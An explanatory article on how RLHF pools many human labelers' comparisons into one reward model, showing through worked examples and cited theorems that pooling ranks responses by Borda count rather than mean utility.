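# Pooling conflicting human preferences into one reward model

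## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving tactful answers, because most people can still say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns many such choices into a score, then trains the system to score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work with modern neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. By 2022 both OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to train language models.

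The choices usually come from many people, who don't always want the same thing. The standard practice is to pool their answers and learn a single score from them. How much harm this does depends on why the people disagree and how the procedure uses their answers.

A *teacher*, also called an annotator, labeler or rater in papers, is a person, or a scripted stand-in for one, whose choices train the system. A *comparison* is one teacher's judgement that one of two responses or behaviours is better. A *reward model* is a learned function that gives each response a single score. The *policy* is the trained system, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every response it might give.

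### The procedure

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps about as clearly as any paper has, for a model that summarises Reddit posts.

They began by hiring labelers to read a post with two summaries and choose the better one. The public dataset holds 64,832 of these choices. Christiano and colleagues instead had contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and a typical answer took three to five seconds. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) had labelers rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of four contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, all from one person looking at one prompt.

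The next step fits a reward model to the comparisons, normally with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

Here x and y are two responses to the same prompt, x ≻ y means that the teacher prefers x, r(x) is the score of x, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point advantage raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point advantage raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons can determine at most the differences between rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human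 Feedback*.

The scores start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them to shrink the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(r) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big)$$

D is the dataset, with the preferred response written first in each pair. Each comparison adds a penalty to the loss, which is small if the model gave the teacher's choice a high probability and large if it didn't. Suppose the model scores x two points above y. The comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the teacher picks x and 2.13 if the teacher picks y. In practice, the reward model is a language model whose final layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number.

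Last, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, under a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x)\,] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy π gives over all the training prompts. The starting policy, π₀, is usually a model that has already learned to imitate human-written examples. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses generated by π, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability under π₀. It is zero when the two policies are the same. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from π₀.

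Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. In three of their runs with the same reward model and starting policy, lowering λ from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 increased the divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and then 19.0. Anthropic's researchers, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), set λ at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

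Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation. These methods still have to combine everyone's choices into one policy.

### Merging the teachers

Say there are n teachers, and Dᵢ is the set of comparisons that teacher i made. *Pooling* means taking the union of D₁ to Dₙ, dropping the teachers' names, and fitting one reward model to the result. Often the names are never recorded in the first place. For example, each record in the database of Christiano and colleagues held two clips and the choice between them, but not who made the choice. The alternative to pooling is to fit a per-teacher reward model to each Dᵢ alone.

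The loss is a sum over comparisons, so teachers who supply more comparisons have more weight in a pooled reward model. At an early stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data.

Pooling rests on an assumption that fits on one line:

$$P_i(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u(x) - u(y)\,]\big) \quad \text{for every teacher } i$$

Here u is a *utility*, a measure of how good a response is by the teacher's own standards. β sets how reliably people pick the better response. At a high β they nearly always do, and at β = 0 they choose at random. (Several papers, including those of Stiennon and Ouyang, use β for the KL coefficient, written λ here.) u has no subscript i because the model assumes that all teachers share one utility function and differ only by random error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the same assumption in *AI Alignment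 From Social Choice Perspectives*, where annotators are interchangeable and conflicting answers are noisy observations of a common truth.

If the assumption holds, pooling is the right thing to do, because with enough data the fitted score approaches βu plus a constant, which ranks every response as u does. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance, the same for everyone, that the human answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy questions.

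Comparisons of a single pair of responses can't show whether people share the same preferences. If 70% of the comparisons between x and y favour x, everyone may mildly prefer x and err 30% of the time, or seven people in ten may always want x and the other three always want y. The best-fitting gap in scores is about 0.85 in both cases, and the loss is the same. In the second case, the scores no longer estimate anybody's utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores instead rank responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others.

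### Why pooling became standard

Researchers pooled labelers' comparisons into one reward model mostly because it was cheap. Ouyang and colleagues write that only one contractor labeled most of their comparisons, "for cost reasons", and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Pooling also requires less data from each labeler. InstructGPT's reward-model dataset covered about 33,000 prompts and the team had about 40 contractors, so an even split would have left some 800 prompts per person, which is little data for training a separate six-billion-parameter reward model for each. A single model trained on all the data can use what it learned from one labeler's comparisons of cover letters when it scores recipes for another labeler.

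There was also a statistical argument for pooling, which is that independent errors cancel. On comparisons that several people had labeled, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect if labelers and researchers all made independent mistakes about one true ranking, equally often on every pair. Under those assumptions, the reported agreement rates for single labelers and for pairs of researchers imply about 78% for a majority of three, so the shared-utility assumption was not absurd, at least on that task.

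Other results also supported pooling. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model, and low-confidence labels were worth keeping. Anthropic's researchers relied on the "wisdom of the crowd" and hoped that varied data would be about as cost-effective as a smaller, heavily checked set.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't resolve disagreement that comes from differing preferences rather than error. If 60% of teachers like short answers and 40% like long ones, ten times the data gives a more precise estimate of the same split.

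### How often early labelers agreed

The rates below date from 2019 to 2023 and are not a guide to present datasets. Of the two sources introduced here, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application of the method to text, and *Safe RLHF* (2023) tested what happens when raters judge helpfulness and safety separately.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
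|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | author and labeler, choosing the best of several | 44% (sentiment), 38% (Reddit summaries) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | labeler and researcher | 77% |
| | two researchers | 73% |
| | two labelers | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | two labelers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| | two labelers who supplied none | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | crowdworker and researcher | about 63% |
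| *Safe RLHF* | crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.65% |
| | crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| | crowdworkers, safety only | 66.53% |

Two coins agree half the time, so 73% on a two-way choice is less impressive than it sounds. (The 2019 figures aren't comparable with the rest, since picking the same best item out of several is harder.)

How labelers are selected and trained probably affects agreement rates too. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers to match the researchers' own judgements, monitored agreement throughout and fired the lowest performers. Anthropic's researchers did not select labelers for agreement, and found a rate of 63%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose. In InstructGPT, by contrast, the labelers who supplied no training data had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more than the screened labelers did. Ouyang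 and colleagues also trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on a group left out, where accuracy was 69.6%, only slightly below the 72.4% for the training groups. A pooled reward model therefore predicts new labelers' preferences fairly well when they resemble the labelers it was trained on.

An agreement rate can't show whether the remaining disagreement was error or conflict, though other tests can. In the summarisation work, researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had talked over. This suggests that much of the disagreement about summaries came from oversights or unsettled criteria, although discussion also creates pressure to conform.

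### Three sources of conflict

*Conflict* is disagreement that arises because teachers have different goals. Unlike error, it remains even when every teacher answers carefully.

Comparisons conflict most obviously when people want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its maker asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from well-off families and would rather read something else, while the poorer students badly want the information. Pooling their answers leads the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though none of the users made a mistake.

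One person's preferences can also conflict if the instructions change. For example, someone comparing two replies to a man locked out of his car might choose the one that explains how to open the door with a wire when asked which is more helpful, but the one that tells him to call a locksmith when asked which is safer. Anthropic's data had this structure, with 44,000 comparisons made for helpfulness and 42,000 made for harmlessness in its core set. Reward models trained on only one kind scored well below chance on the other, so they often gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. Training on a mixture worked much better, particularly for large models. The researchers guessed that the model first works out from the conversation which kind of judgement applies, and then scores accordingly. Pooling does less damage when the prompt indicates which instruction applies.

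In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall verdict, as one would expect if people weigh the two differently. The weighting also changed during the InstructGPT project, where labelers prioritized helpfulness when they made the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

People also differ in what they have the expertise to judge. A patient can tell which of two leaflets is easier to follow, and a pharmacist can tell which one gets the dose right. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) give a robotics example in *LEMUR*. Ordinary operators can judge whether a robot arm put the object in the right place, but it takes an expert to judge whether the grip was stable or will wear out the parts. They warn that combining both sets of answers into one reward dilutes the expert signal. Both groups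 are careful and right about what they can see, but operators are easier to find, so a pooled dataset will tend to contain more of their answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the information missing in all these cases *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a comparison but is not part of the reward model's input. It may be the student's income, the question on the screen or the pharmacist's training.

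### What developers disclose

Little is public about how developers currently merge preferences. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from an RLHF course that covers events up to 2026, Lambert calls collecting and processing preference data the most opaque part of modern post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant). Very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developer gathered it. Lambert's best examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Contracts with data vendors often forbid releasing the data.

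According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs of responses labeled "chosen" and "rejected", even where the labeler used a graded scale. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey still describes training a reward model and then a policy as the standard framework. It formally defines a data point as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, with no index for the labeler. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent deployments reduce the labels to a majority vote before fitting the reward model and treat the margin as noise. But a majority vote needs several labels on the same pair, and OpenAI's early datasets mostly had one. With one label per pair, there is no margin to discard, and any conflict between labelers is spread across different pairs, where nobody can see it directly.

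For a commercial model, outsiders usually can't find out whether the developer recorded who judged what, mixed labels made under different instructions, or how it handled split opinions. Published statements of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, don't provide this information. Lambert complains that nobody outside can check how such a document is translated into labels and then into a trained model. Labelers' instructions would help, but labs normally keep them private. OpenAI released the full set for InstructGPT in 2022, but the document later disappeared from public view. Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

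## What a pooled reward model learns when teachers disagree

When teachers want different things, fitting one reward model to their labels averages their choices without accounting for how much they care. Averaging how much they care could rank the same responses in the opposite order. Outsiders can work this out even though they rarely see how a developer merged its labels.

### Averaging choices instead of utilities

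Suppose that teacher i has a personal utility function uᵢ, chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and supplies a share wᵢ of the comparisons between x and y. With enough data, the proportion of those comparisons that favour x approaches

$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_i w_i\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u_i(x) - u_i(y)\,]\big)$$

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same weighted sum for groups of people and shows that minimising the cross-entropy loss moves the reward model's predictions towards that sum.

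Take two responses and set β to 1. Of the teachers, 60% prefer x by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer y by 6. Someone in the majority picks x with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and someone in the minority picks it with probability σ(−6) = 0.002. The pooled chance of x is

$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.002 \approx 0.529$$

The reward model matches this rate by scoring x about 0.12 above y. But x's mean utility minus y's is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so people are better off with y on average.

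The pooled model can rank the options wrongly because the logistic curve flattens at the ends, where a stronger preference barely raises how often a teacher picks their favourite. A teacher who prefers y by 6 units cares three times as much as one who prefers x by 2, but picks their favourite 99.8% of the time, compared with 88.1%. If the minority prefers y by 6 units, y has the higher mean utility whenever the majority prefers x by less than 4. The pooled model scores y higher only when the majority prefers x by less than about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 4, it scores x higher even though y has the higher mean utility.

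Mean utility is a debatable standard. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) defend it on the grounds that comparisons can't reveal a constant added to all of one person's utilities, so a sensible rule for merging utilities should give the same ranking whatever the constants are. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums do this, and equal weight per person is the natural version. Equal weighting still assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. In the Bradley–Terry model, a teacher who cares more can't be distinguished from one who is merely more careful, because choices depend only on the utility gap multiplied by β, the teacher's consistency. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of merging rule a social and policy question.

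### Three gaits for a robot

Suppose people are teaching a legged robot to walk, and it can walk fast, at a medium pace or slowly. Group A, 60% of the teachers, wants speed, while group B, the other 40%, wants caution. Both groups consider the medium gait nearly as good as their favourite. Every teacher makes the same number of comparisons and always picks the gait with the higher utility for them.

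| | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to group A (60%) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Utility to group B (40%) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Mean utility | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reward in the pooled model | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |

Group A picks the faster gait in every pair and group B picks the slower one, so the faster gait wins 60% of the time. Fast therefore has a Borda count of 0.6. Medium wins 60% of its comparisons with slow and 40% of its comparisons with fast, so its Borda count is 0.5. The pooled rewards rank the gaits in the same order. The fast gait comes first even though it is worth nothing to 40% of the teachers, and the medium gait, which everyone would have been happy with, comes second.

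The scores don't reproduce the data either. They imply that fast beats medium 57% of the time and slow 63% of the time, when both true rates are 60%. Collecting more comparisons can't remove this error, because in a Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of fast beating slow must equal the log-odds of fast beating medium plus the log-odds of medium beating slow. If those last two win rates are both 60%, each has log-odds of 0.405, so the log-odds of fast beating slow must be 0.811, which is a win rate of 69%. The actual rate is 60%, so no three scores fit all three pairs, and the best-fitting scores are slightly off for every pair.

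This would be hard to notice from the training loss. The best scores give a loss of about 0.675 per comparison, compared with 0.673 for a model that could predict 60% on every pair. Always predicting 50% would give 0.693.

A Bradley–Terry mixture is an average of several Bradley–Terry models with fixed weights. A review, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), describes such mixtures as practically appealing but notoriously difficult to analyse. Shirali and colleagues prove that no single Bradley–Terry model can represent at least one such mixture. With three or more options, a single model usually can't represent a mixture, because it needs log-odds that add up along every chain of options, and those of an average do so only by coincidence. With two options, a single model can match any win rate because it has only one reward gap to fit. *MiCRo* (2025), a paper on learning several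 reward functions from mixed preferences, describes fitting one function as resulting in systematic underfitting. Chakraborty and colleagues treat the fitted model as matching the weighted average of the groups' choices, which is right only if some reward function can produce that average. No reward function can do so for the three gaits.

They also prove a lower bound on the distance between a pooled reward's parameters and those that would suit one group. The bound grows as the group's choices become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

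### The Borda theorem

The order of the gaits follows from the Borda theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Suppose that the pairs are a uniformly random sample of all possible pairs, that the comparisons are unlimited, and that every option can take any score at all. Then for any two options a and b,

$$r(a) > r(b) \iff B(a) > B(b), \qquad B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

where m is the number of options and B is the Borda count. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each option as tying with itself. This moves every count towards one half and leaves the order alone.)

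The proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to r(a) is zero. Working out that derivative gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for option a if it meets every other option once. The right side is the number option a actually gets, on average. The model can therefore be wrong about every pair and still be right about each option's total, as with the fast gait, where 57% and 63% average to 60%. Adding one half to both sides, as if option a had also met itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of the score for every option. An option with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score.

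The fitted scores will have the Borda order no matter why the teachers choose as they do, even if they make mistakes, follow different instructions or want opposite things. The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed his voting rule in the 18th century, and Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Because pooling amounts to Borda's rule, it has the same known problems with duplicate options, majority cycles and insincere voters.

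Real datasets meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. If one option wins every comparison, its best score is infinite, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores. The theorem still holds with this penalty. The assumption that every option can take any score is a bigger idealisation, because a real reward model is a neural network, where changing the score of one response also changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the reward must be a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first.

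Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for any dataset in which both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution, which need not be uniform. A response's Borda count is then its chance of beating another draw from that distribution. If a developer picks pairs in some other way, the order of win rates can differ from the order of scores, much as a football team with easy fixtures can win more often than a better team.

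Under this relaxation, the ranking depends on how often the developer happened to sample each response. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, x, y and z. The first type values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4, so y has the highest mean utility. If x and y are equally common in the data, the pooled ranking puts y first when z makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but x first when z makes up 4%. The users' preferences are the same in both cases, and unlimited data doesn't remove the difference.

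To see how often sampling matters, they took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and used the replies to estimate how much each group of respondents valued each answer option. On about 80% of the questions, the Borda order stayed the same however often each option appeared. On the other 306, some change in sampling would alter the order, and on 136 of those it would also alter which option came first. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, the third of the four answers had the highest Borda count, though it was only the second or third preference of each political group. But "not at all likely" had the highest mean utility. A modest shift in sampling changed the Borda winner. I wouldn't read much into the exact percentages, because people were reporting their own plans and never compared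 the options in pairs.

### Why strong preferences lose weight

When teachers answer without error, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count has another form, which makes the difference from mean utility plain:

$$B(a) = \sum_i w_i\, F_i\big(u_i(a)\big), \qquad \bar{u}(a) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(a)$$

Here ū(a) is the mean utility of a, and Fᵢ converts teacher i's utility for an option into its percentile in that teacher's ranking of all the options. Borda therefore averages an option's positions in the teachers' rankings. The medium gait is in the middle of both groups' rankings, so it counts as 0.5 for everyone. It would still count as 0.5 if its utility to them were 0.99 or 0.01.

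If a teacher's utilities follow a bell curve, the percentile function has an S shape, like the logistic curve. It flattens for options the teacher loves or hates, so very strong preferences count for less than they would if utilities were averaged.

The college-aid chatbot shows who can lose from this. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of its users might come from well-off families. Suppose reading about the Pell Grant lowers each of these users' utility by 1 unit and raises each poorer user's by 10. Utility then rises by 1.2 units on average. But if everyone answers without error, the grant information wins only 20% of its comparisons against other content, and its reward is about 1.4 points lower. Raising the benefit to poorer students from 10 units to 1,000 wouldn't change any of the comparisons.

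Flattening can be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and a rule that limits everyone's influence gives some protection against that. But nothing in a pooled dataset distinguishes a student who needs the money from someone who feels just as strongly about fonts.

A pooled reward model can rank options wrongly even when the majority ranks them correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three options. Option a has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Option b has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and option c has a utility of 2 for everyone. The mean utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. A majority agrees with this order on every pair, since a beats both b and c 60% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time. But the pooled model puts b first, because b's frequent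 wins over c give it a Borda count of 0.65, while a has only 0.6. If the dataset had left out c, which has the lowest mean utility and loses to both of the others, a would have come first.

Pooling penalises the compromise in the gaits example, but it can also favour a compromise too much. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that tends to reward broad acceptability, and Shirali and colleagues give a case where it does so excessively. One third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The remaining third value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have a mean utility of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, yet the pooled ranking puts medium first, although medium beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time. The direction of the error depends on users' particular preferences,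 so a developer who suspects conflict can't correct for it by shifting the policy towards or away from the middle.

### When pooling gets the order right

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled reward ranks options by their mean utility across teachers if two conditions hold. First, individual teachers' deviations from the mean have the same distribution for every option and are independent from one option to the next. Second, any advantage in mean utility, however small, gives an option a better than even chance against its rival. The option with the higher mean then wins more than half of its direct comparisons with the other, and does at least as well as the other against every remaining option. Normal and uniform distributions both meet the second condition.

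Independent deviations describe mistakes and personal quirks well, because a labeler who misreads one summary isn't especially likely to misread the next one in the same direction. They don't describe conflict well, because somebody who likes short answers tends to like all the short ones. The deviations in the gait example are neither identical nor independent. For fast they are +0.4 in group A and −0.6 in group B, for slow they are the exact opposite, and for medium they are zero.

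Pooling also works if each teacher's utilities are evenly spaced from the worst option to the best, and that range is the same for everyone. Percentiles then rise linearly with utility. If the medium gait had been worth 0.5 to both groups, the mean utilities of the three gaits would have been 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the same as their Borda counts.

Teachers' errors can improve the pooled ranking. If the teachers keep the original utilities but follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5, someone in group A picks fast over medium only 73% of the time, and fast over slow 99% of the time. Teachers make more errors when their preferences are weak, so the win rates carry some information about strength of preference. The Borda counts become 0.63 for medium, 0.52 for fast and 0.35 for slow, and the pooled model ranks the medium gait first, as mean utility does. Errors become rarer as β rises, and the fast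 gait returns to the top once β exceeds about 9.7. Telling labelers to be more careful can therefore make the pooled ranking worse if they don't share a goal, though it is sound advice if they do.

Shirali and colleagues express the general condition as an approximation. Pooling works to the extent that the average of the teachers' choice probabilities is close to the choice probability of an average teacher:

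$$\sum_i w_i\, \sigma(\Delta_i) \approx \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\, \Delta_i\Big)$$

where Δᵢ is teacher i's utility gap between two options, multiplied by β. If all the gaps are the same, the two sides are equal. They are also close if the gaps differ but all lie between about −1 and 1, where the logistic curve is nearly straight. The approximation breaks down when preferences are both strong and divided, as in the two-option case, where the gaps were 2 and −6.

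### What comparisons cannot reveal

No algorithm can always rank options correctly by mean utility from pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options and two imaginary populations. Option a is worth 0 to everyone in both. In one population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its mean utility is 1. In the other, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, so its mean utility is −1. Error-free teachers split evenly between a and b in both populations, so any deterministic algorithm gets the same data and returns the same ranking, which must be wrong for at least one population.

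The problem persists even with realistic teachers, whose mistakes carry information about how much they care. The 60–40 population in the two-option case favours x in 52.9% of comparisons, although its mean utility gap is −1.2. A population in which everyone prefers x by 0.12 favours x at the same rate, and there the higher score for x is correct. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises for any rule relating utility gaps to choice probabilities, unless the relation is linear.

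Shirali and colleagues prove the stronger result that, under any continuous choice model, no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than chance at finding the mean-utility ranking from a bounded number of anonymous comparisons. One of their arguments works by diluting a population with indifferent people. If we replace 99% of any population with people who are indifferent between all the options, and multiply the utilities of the remaining 1% by a hundred, the mean utilities stay the same but nearly all of the data become coin flips. Because we can dilute the population as much as we like, any given number of comparisons is too few for some population. Such populations are extreme, and the theorem only rules out a guarantee, so it doesn't imply that pooling usually fails.

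Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user. They explain that the problem would go away if the chance of picking x rose linearly with a teacher's utility for it. Counting wins would then amount to adding up utilities, and large numbers of anonymous choices would be enough. Alternatively, if one person answered each pair many times, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit could recover that person's utilities, up to a constant. This method works on a single teacher, so it needs a record of which answers came from that teacher.

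### Tests on trained reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked their theorem in a simulation where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option *a* below 0.8 at *a*. For an option *a* above 0.8, half the people valued it at 2*a* and the other half at nothing, so its mean utility was still *a*. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count. Options just below 0.8 ranked highest, while those above 0.8, which had the highest mean utilities, ranked near the middle.

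They then trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, starting from the language model Llama-2-7B. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, so that the conversation no longer indicated whether the answers had been judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

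| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda-style averaging. The result fits that account without singling it out, since almost any way of blending the two sets of labels would land somewhere between the two separate models. The labels were also noisy, as GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it worked under the same instruction. (The paper's proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one.)

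Shirali and colleagues could compare a pooled reward model with mean utility directly because they invented the teachers' preferences. They took prompts and responses from the same Anthropic dataset and simulated three types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model based on Llama-3-8B ordered 89.6% of the test pairs as mean utility would. A model trained with a loss designed to recover mean utility, which required all three types to agree on the label for every pair, reached 93.9%. Pooling therefore explains about 4 of the 10 percentage points of error, and the rest came from other causes, such as limited data or imperfect training. The effect of pooling on a typical pair was modest, at least with these three types of user.

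## When the pooled ranking overrides the teachers

Pooling turns many people's choices into one ranking, so it is a voting rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, offers some simple requirements for judging it. The winner shouldn't change because somebody entered the same option three times. A strong majority should be detectable in the scores. Teachers shouldn't gain by lying. And if every teacher prefers one option to another, the ranking should put that option higher. Pooling fails the first three because it amounts to Borda's rule, and it can fail the fourth when the reward model can't score each response freely.

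### Near-duplicates

In the gait example, 60% of teachers want a fast robot, 40% want a slow one, and the pooled model ranks the fast gait first. A second version of the example adds two copies of the slow gait, one with a slight wobble and the other with a slightly bigger one. Everyone prefers less wobble, and nobody's opinion of the three original gaits changes.

| Borda count | Fast | Medium | Slow | First copy | Second copy |
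|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gaits | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | | |
| With the copies | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

The slow gait now ranks first. It still loses 60–40 to both the fast and medium gaits, but it wins every comparison with its own copies, and those wins count as much as any others.

Adding copies of an option can change the winner, even if nobody can tell the copies apart. In an earlier example, option a beat both of its rivals 60–40, but option b came first because it beat c 90% of the time. If we add two identical copies of option a, and teachers choose between any two of the identical options by coin flip, option a has a Borda count of 0.55 and b has 0.525, so a wins.

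Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that a dataset may contain many paraphrases of one substantive answer, and that the number of paraphrases depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses as well as on people's preferences. Paraphrases are hard to remove, unlike exact copies.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) formally define the requirement in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. If someone adds a response very close to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score and all other scores should barely move. They prove that the standard fit violates this and propose weighting the comparisons. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights,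 so ten paraphrases of one answer share roughly the weight a single version would have had.

Their guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually with distance, so choices between near-identical responses are close to coin flips. The wobbling gaits break that assumption. Suppose fast, medium and slow gaits each take up a third of the space, and the three slow gaits split their third equally. If teachers can't see the wobble, weighting restores the original order. If they always see it, weighting puts fast first again, but slow ahead of medium.

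The weights also depend on which measure of distance someone chooses. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" may have similar text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts), even though the answers mean opposite things. Procaccia and colleagues' evidence is one case study, in which language models judged answers to a single prompt. Adding clones changed the standard model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's.

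### Majorities that cancel out

Three equally large groups of teachers might rank the gaits differently. The first ranks them fast, medium, slow. The second ranks them medium, slow, fast, and the third slow, fast, medium. Two thirds of teachers then prefer fast to medium, two thirds prefer medium to slow, and two thirds prefer slow to fast. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and it arises even though each teacher's ranking is consistent.

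Every gait has a Borda count of 0.5, so the pooled model gives all three the same reward and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair. It would learn the same rewards from a population that didn't care how the robot walked. The training loss is 0.693 per comparison in both cases, although a model that predicted each pair separately would reach 0.637 on the cyclic preferences.

No single ranking could do much better, since any order of the three gaits contradicts a two-thirds majority on at least one pair. But the three gaits get equal rewards, so a developer has to look at the win rates to see the conflict and decide what to do about it. Methods that train a policy on the win rates, such as Nash learning from human feedback, keep this information.

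### Gaining by lying

If everyone in the original two groups is honest, the fast gait wins and group B's utility is 0. Group B can do better by claiming to like the medium gait best, then slow, then fast. Medium then wins all its comparisons with slow and 40% of those with fast, which gives it a Borda count of 0.7 against 0.6 for fast. Medium therefore comes first, and group B's utility rises to 0.8.

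Group A can answer with a lie of its own, by ranking medium last.

| | Group B honest | Group B ranks medium first |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A honest** | Fast wins (A gets 1, B gets 0) | Medium wins (A gets 0.8, B gets 0.8) |
| **Group A ranks medium last** | Slow wins (A gets 0, B gets 1) | Fast wins (A gets 1, B gets 0) |

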